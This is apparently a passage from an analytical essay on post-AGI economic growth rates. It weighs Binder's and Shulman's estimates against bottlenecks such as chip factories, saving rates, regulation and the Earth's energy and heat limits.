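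Shulman is therefore right to look at energy payback first if the economy runs on solar panels like today's. But better panels, even Binder's lightweight design, could not make the economy double much faster than every five or six months if other industries kept their present methods. Doubling every month would require those industries to improve severalfold too. Binder thinks that could be hardest for robots, vehicles and silicon chips, which have long supply chains and need advanced manufacturing.

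### The dispute over chip factories

Some commenters on Binder's work expect advanced chips to be the bottleneck. They doubt that higher spending can quickly expand such a complex industry, and one suggested that a chip shortage might not appear until the fourth doubling.

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory, describes what could limit the speedup. A leading-edge factory takes two to four years to build. Wafers, the silicon discs that become chips, can take months to pass through thousands of processing steps, and a change at one step may cause defects hundreds of steps later. Factories have historically needed one to two years of trial runs and adjustments to produce enough working chips. AI could analyse each run much faster, but it would still have to wait for the wafers to be processed.

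The most advanced chip factories also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* reports that the only supplier, ASML, has backlogs of several years that limit new production lines.

The Samsung engineer concludes that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to at most 18.2%, even with humanoid robots. At that rate, capacity would double in just over four years. But the engineer says the size of this effect is a guess, and the forecast covers only the next two to three years. The article also gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The construction and testing times are better evidence than the forecast.

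Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of the economy's equipment to hold it back, and that the industry can make up for long lead times by expanding production. A rough calculation supports this. If a chip factory takes four years to build, its materials sit unused for about two years on average. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, they cost the economy 3.3 times as much as materials it can use at once. Data centres take up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so even if everything in them cost 3.3 times as much, they would take up only about another 1% of output.

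ASML's backlog is also a poor measure of how long production takes. Customers wait years because they order more machines than ASML can make, but the Samsung engineer estimates that assembling one takes four to five months. Binder's later calculations include assembly time but not time in the queue.

This reply works only if the chip industry can expand when it gets more money and materials. If ASML's lens makers cannot train workers for new plants quickly, higher spending only lengthens the queue of orders. djbinder conceded that the analysis did not cover chips in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry.

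The two sides also partly describe different periods. The Samsung engineer looks at the first few years, while Binder describes an economy that has already built the industries it needs. A chip shortage could delay the first few doublings but have little effect on later ones.

Another commenter suggested making more of the older kinds of chips, which do not need the most advanced lithography. If that made computing ten times as expensive, Binder's tenfold test suggests that the economy could still double in about 18 months, not counting mining and lags. That is slower than the main estimate but far faster than today's growth.

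### What industry averages can hide

Binder had equipment data for only about 70 broad industry groups, so each of the 398 industries gets its group's average. A chip factory is therefore assumed to need only as much equipment per dollar of sales as the average electronics maker. On Shulman's figures, TSMC owns about $1.40 of plant and equipment for each dollar of yearly revenue, which is probably well above that average.

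Averaging across industries can also make growth look too slow. When Binder used international data with only 45 industries, the calculated American growth rate was 0.54 a year instead of 0.61, mainly because broad groups mix industries that need little equipment with others that need a lot. But even a table with many more industries would not show how quickly a specialised supplier could expand, because it records only what firms bought in a particular year.

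A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's work shows rapid growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair because the von Neumann rate is a maximum for an economy that already has the right mix of industries and reinvests everything. Today's economy would need several years to reach that mix.

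Keeping production methods fixed probably makes the growth estimate too low in the long run. Binder expects AI researchers to outnumber human ones within a few doublings and to change production completely. An engineer who commented on Binder's work estimated that an economy with machines a fifth of the normal size would double in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run faster at smaller scales. The estimate was crude, and some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, does not speed up when made smaller.

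New methods can also depend on parts that hardly existed in 2017. The tables have no humanoid robot industry, so Binder constructed one from what makers of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment buy. Robot hands, which Shulman considers the scarcest part, have no entry of their own.

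## What could keep growth below the physical limit?

The maximum growth rates assume an economy that already specialises in copying itself, and no country has one. The United States produces plenty of restaurant meals and medical care but far less machinery and raw metal than rapid growth would need. Even with full automation, it would have to start with the machine tools, power plants and building firms it has now.

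### Starting from today's economy

Binder estimated how long the change would take in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026). In the simplest version, investors put a share s of national output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If it takes k dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the new sector matches the whole of today's economy after

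t = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

years. Because s sits inside a logarithm, the size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little. If investors put in 13% of output, about what the United States now spends on buildings, equipment and housing, the economy doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve.

Binder's fuller model covers 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides how hard to run each factory and what to build next, while keeping consumption at today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, since they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of equipment. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size. At emergency utilisation, and with new plants starting work immediately, its first three doublings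 take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. Realistic construction lags stretch the first doubling to about four years.

Recycling existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion worth, but much of it is housing, and people are using most of the rest.

The planner makes no mistakes and has full automation from the first day, so real investors would probably take longer. But the economy may already have shifted heavily towards robots and data centres when full automation arrives, and better production methods than those of 2017 would also shorten the process. Binder expects the boom to begin with rising prices for physical goods, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and thinks factories might even hire more people for a while.

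Shulman's own examples of fast growth also imply doubling times of years. He told 80,000 Hours that companies such as Tesla and Amazon have grown by 30 to 50% a year while building factories and warehouses, which means doubling every 1.7 to 2.6 years. Wiblin objected that a whole economy can't draw workers and supplies from outside itself, as a growing company can. Shulman answered that Tesla bought so many batteries that its suppliers had to expand too. That is true of batteries, but Tesla could double in size without the steel industry or the power grid doubling too. The first doubling of the economy is very unlikely to take only months, though later ones might.

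### How much would people consume?

The maximum rates also assume that the economy reinvests everything. Economists often estimate saving with a model named after Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The best growth rate is then

(r − ρ) / θ,

where r is the maximum growth rate and ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which people value future consumption less. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values another dollar half as much, and if θ is 2, a quarter as much.

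In Binder's illustration, saving of this kind lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year at emergency utilisation, and from 0.95 to 0.57 if plants never stop. The doubling times become 2.2 and 1.2 years. These results imply a discount rate of about 10% and a θ of about 1.5. Ten percent is high, but people who fear a catastrophe or political upheaval may well care less about the future. With a discount rate of 2%, growth at emergency utilisation would be 0.38 a year, with a doubling time of 1.8 years.

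In all these cases, people reinvest more than half of what the economy could reinvest, while Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Nobody knows whether Americans would save that much more. Estimates of θ come from ordinary economies, where no one can earn 59% a year on their savings.

Binder's transition model shows what happens if less output is saved. Its planner invests at most a fixed share of output and never lets consumption fall below today's level. The times below are for utilities at emergency utilisation and assume the same construction lag for every industry.

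| Share of output invested | Construction lag | First doubling (years) | Fourfold growth (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | More than 10 |

Investing more than about 70% brings no further gain at first, because the industries that make machinery cannot expand any faster.

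Binder's main reply is that competition would push saving up. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at up to 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has more than twice the output of the second. Firms competing for markets face the same pressure. Binder calculates, though, that the economy of the country reinvesting half would still double every 20 months, as would the goods and services reaching its people.

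Growth could also stay below the physical limit if people didn't want so much output. A commenter on Binder's work asked who would buy a car every other day. A related worry is that if owners spent all their income on more machines, production would grow faster than consumption, profits would collapse and the boom would end in something like China's empty housing developments. Ordinary demand could probably support the first few doublings, since Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Beyond that, growth would continue at full speed only if someone wanted a great many weapons, laboratories or space projects, as states in an arms race might. It could slow in a peaceful world of rich consumers.

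### Tasks and inputs that cannot expand

Imagine a workshop where 20 people make 100 robots a week, and each robot needs equal work on each of 20 tasks. If AI takes over 19 of the tasks, all 20 people can move to the remaining one and make 2,000 robots a week. After that, output cannot rise until the workshop hires more people or automates the last task. Binder applies the same arithmetic to the whole economy and expects engineers to automate the last tasks before output has grown twentyfold.

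Twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, engineers would have more than four years to finish the job, but at one a month, only about four months. The example also assumes that anyone can do the last task. If only the person who did it before has the skill, the workshop still makes 100 robots a week, however good the other machines are.

Scarce materials can hold back output in the same way, unless manufacturers find substitutes. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a process that takes a certain number of days, such as growing a crystal or cooling metal, could also limit growth, just as pregnancy limits human population growth. He had looked for such a process that would stop fast growth and had not found a good candidate. The long test runs at new chip factories may be one, though the industry could partly make up for them by building more factories at once.

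Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed nine objections to very fast growth and found that many of them lack numbers. People who expect land or energy to run short, for example, rarely calculate how much growth could happen first. Erdil and Besiroglu set a lower bar than Shulman, asking whether world output could grow by 30% a year, which would double it every 2.6 years. In one of their models, the economy passes this rate if an AI worker costs less than

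$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people save. They estimate that enough computing to match a human brain costs about $15,000, so saving a fifth of output would be enough. Adding a quarter of a $30,000 robot, since Binder assumes that one robot replaces four workers, raises the cost to $22,500 and the necessary saving to about 27%. That is still an ordinary saving rate for a fast-growing country.

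Another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models adds research. If a 1% increase in capital raises output by β percent, growth keeps accelerating when β is above 0.68. The threshold would be 1 without research, and they lower it by 0.32 using an estimate of how hard new ideas are to find. One critic objects that a small change in β can reverse the result, because growth eventually fades if β is slightly below the threshold and output grows toward infinity if it is slightly above. The critic also doubts that 0.32 would hold for a vast number of AI researchers, who would use up the easier discoveries. American research productivity already halves about every 13 years.

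This is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which growth accelerates without end. It matters less for Shulman's basic argument, because copying existing machines requires no new ideas. Suppose there is no research and β is 0.9, so that copying brings slightly diminishing returns. Ignoring wear, the growth rate falls by a fifth once capital has grown tenfold and by half once it has grown a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings. The criticism applies more to the one-month figure, because that figure requires much better solar panels, which someone has to invent.

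In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which can limit economic growth, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while everything else grows. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless that work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Producing energy and moving goods are likely bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

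Restrepo proves that if AI can do every task with a finite amount of computing power, and computing power grows without limit, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. A bottleneck task done only by people would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew, until it was worth using scarce computing power to automate it. Once all the bottleneck work is automated, output grows as fast as computing power, even if people keep some supplementary work.

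The proof doesn't show how fast this happens, because it takes the growth of computing power as given, while Shulman wants to know how quickly machines could produce more computing power. It also assumes that AI can do every task, including physical work, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that assumption.

### Physical output and GDP

Some economists' objections are about GDP, which can grow much more slowly than the number of factories. The economist Phil Trammell points out in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians calculate its growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending, and those shares change as prices change.

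Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on services that only humans provide. If factories double their output and services stay the same, real GDP rises by 50%. If goods then become so cheap that they account for only a tenth of spending, doubling factory output again raises real GDP by just 10%. Economists call this shift in spending towards slow-improving sectors a Baumol effect, and it is one reason farming is now a small part of rich economies. New products make real GDP even harder to interpret because they have no earlier price for comparison.

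Shulman thinks that even GDP would rise enormously. He told 80,000 Hours that if human services grew from 1% of the economy to 99%, everything else might have grown a thousandfold or more by then, and people would be consuming at least a hundred times as much. The exception would be if people cared about almost nothing except things like the original *Mona Lisa*. This is a strong argument that people could become much richer, but GDP could still take much longer to double than the stock of machines.

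A preference for human singers or babysitters slows GDP growth but not the expansion of factories. Low saving, material shortages and tasks that only people can do in a mine, chip plant or power station slow both. Falling research productivity doesn't stop machines from copying themselves, but it delays the inventions that would let them do it faster.

### Regulation and deliberate slowing

Rich countries often block new homes, factories and power stations, so Wiblin asked Shulman why they would allow a hundredfold increase in construction. Shulman answered that only some places need to allow it. If the United States refused, he expects that the United Arab Emirates would agree if it could multiply its income a hundredfold, and that its success would put pressure on everyone else. Binder makes the same argument about neighbouring American states.

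Strict rules can hold back a useful technology, as they did with nuclear power, which became uncompetitive in most countries even though it is much safer than fossil fuels. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the rewards of nuclear power were too small to overcome those rules. France got cheap electricity from its reactors, but the country could not supply the whole world or sell power at a tenth of the price of fossil fuels. No country lost the Cold War because it had too few civilian reactors. By contrast, a self-copying industry could spread from one permissive country to its trading partners, and then to the oceans and space.

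Shulman's argument about permissive countries is weaker early on than he suggests. A permissive country would need advanced chips and the machines that make them, and a few countries control the supply. Shulman says that Dutch cooperation is very important to American export controls on chips, because the Netherlands is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML. The supplier countries could therefore hold back a permissive country for years, until it learned to make the equipment itself.

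Military competition is probably a stronger force. Shulman compares automated industry to nuclear weapons, which the great powers either built or guarded against by joining alliances. At one doubling a month, a country with a one-year lead would have 4,096 times as much industry as when it started. At one doubling a year, a two-year lead would still give it four times the output of a rival that started out equal.

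Yet the same danger gives rivals a reason to make a deal. Shulman thinks each side would dislike being helpless more than it would like to dominate the other. He accepts that if the great powers could agree to limit the military advantage from explosive growth, there could be "a significant slowdown". They would have to start early, because negotiating a treaty and setting up ways to verify compliance takes years. At full speed, he says, a single election cycle would be like one that spanned the whole Industrial Revolution, with a prime minister elected in 1800 still in office today.

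Wiblin suggested that people might demand more safety as they grew richer. Shulman replied that voters would also want the cures that faster science could bring. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell adds that people usually become more willing to give up consumption for safety as they grow richer, but that new goods can reverse this. Greater wealth alone therefore gives little reason to expect people to become more or less cautious.

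Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally take lasting global coordination, which becomes harder as AI gets cheaper to train. Binder likewise argued in Moorhouse's interview that competition makes restraint unstable. The forum user Vasco Grilo objected that Binder's work gives little evidence of how likely rapid growth is. His objection is strongest on regulation, because data on what industries such as steelworks buy can't show what governments will permit.

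The probabilities people give are therefore mostly judgements. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, and warn against putting much confidence in that estimate. Shulman gave no number for a regulatory slowdown, but said he was happy to argue about whether the chance was 10% or 90%.

### Land and waste heat

If nobody stopped it, growth on Earth would eventually reach a limit. On Shulman's figures, a tenth of the sunlight reaching the Earth is 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, about eleven doublings from today's energy use. Those doublings would take less than a year at one a month, or about eleven years at one a year. If the first took four years, as in Binder's transition model, and the rest took a year each, they would take 14 years.

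Land could run out sooner. Binder's film panels would deliver 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site, so generating 2 × 10¹⁶ watts would take about 500 million square kilometres, roughly the Earth's entire surface. Panels twice as efficient would need half that area. If the film panels covered only a tenth of the world's land, they would supply about 60 times today's energy, which amounts to six doublings. Shulman notes that most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and that a rich society might choose to leave the oceans empty.

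Nuclear power needs far less land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth sheds heat by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. Producing 2 × 10¹⁶ watts from nuclear plants would add about 39 watts per square metre, a sixth of what the planet radiates now. That would warm the planet by roughly 10°C, before counting further warming from melting ice and extra water vapour. To keep the direct warming below 1°C, nuclear output would have to stay under about 190 times today's energy use, which allows seven or eight doublings. Solar panels add much less heat because most of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels absorb more than the pale sand they cover.

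These limits determine how long growth can last but have almost no effect on how fast it starts, because today's economy uses so little of the available sunlight that it could double a few times without coming close to them.

Growth could continue in space. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and room to release heat as Earth does. Even that allows only 31 more doublings, which would take less than three years at one a month. But trips between planets take months or years, so growth that far from Earth would probably be slower.
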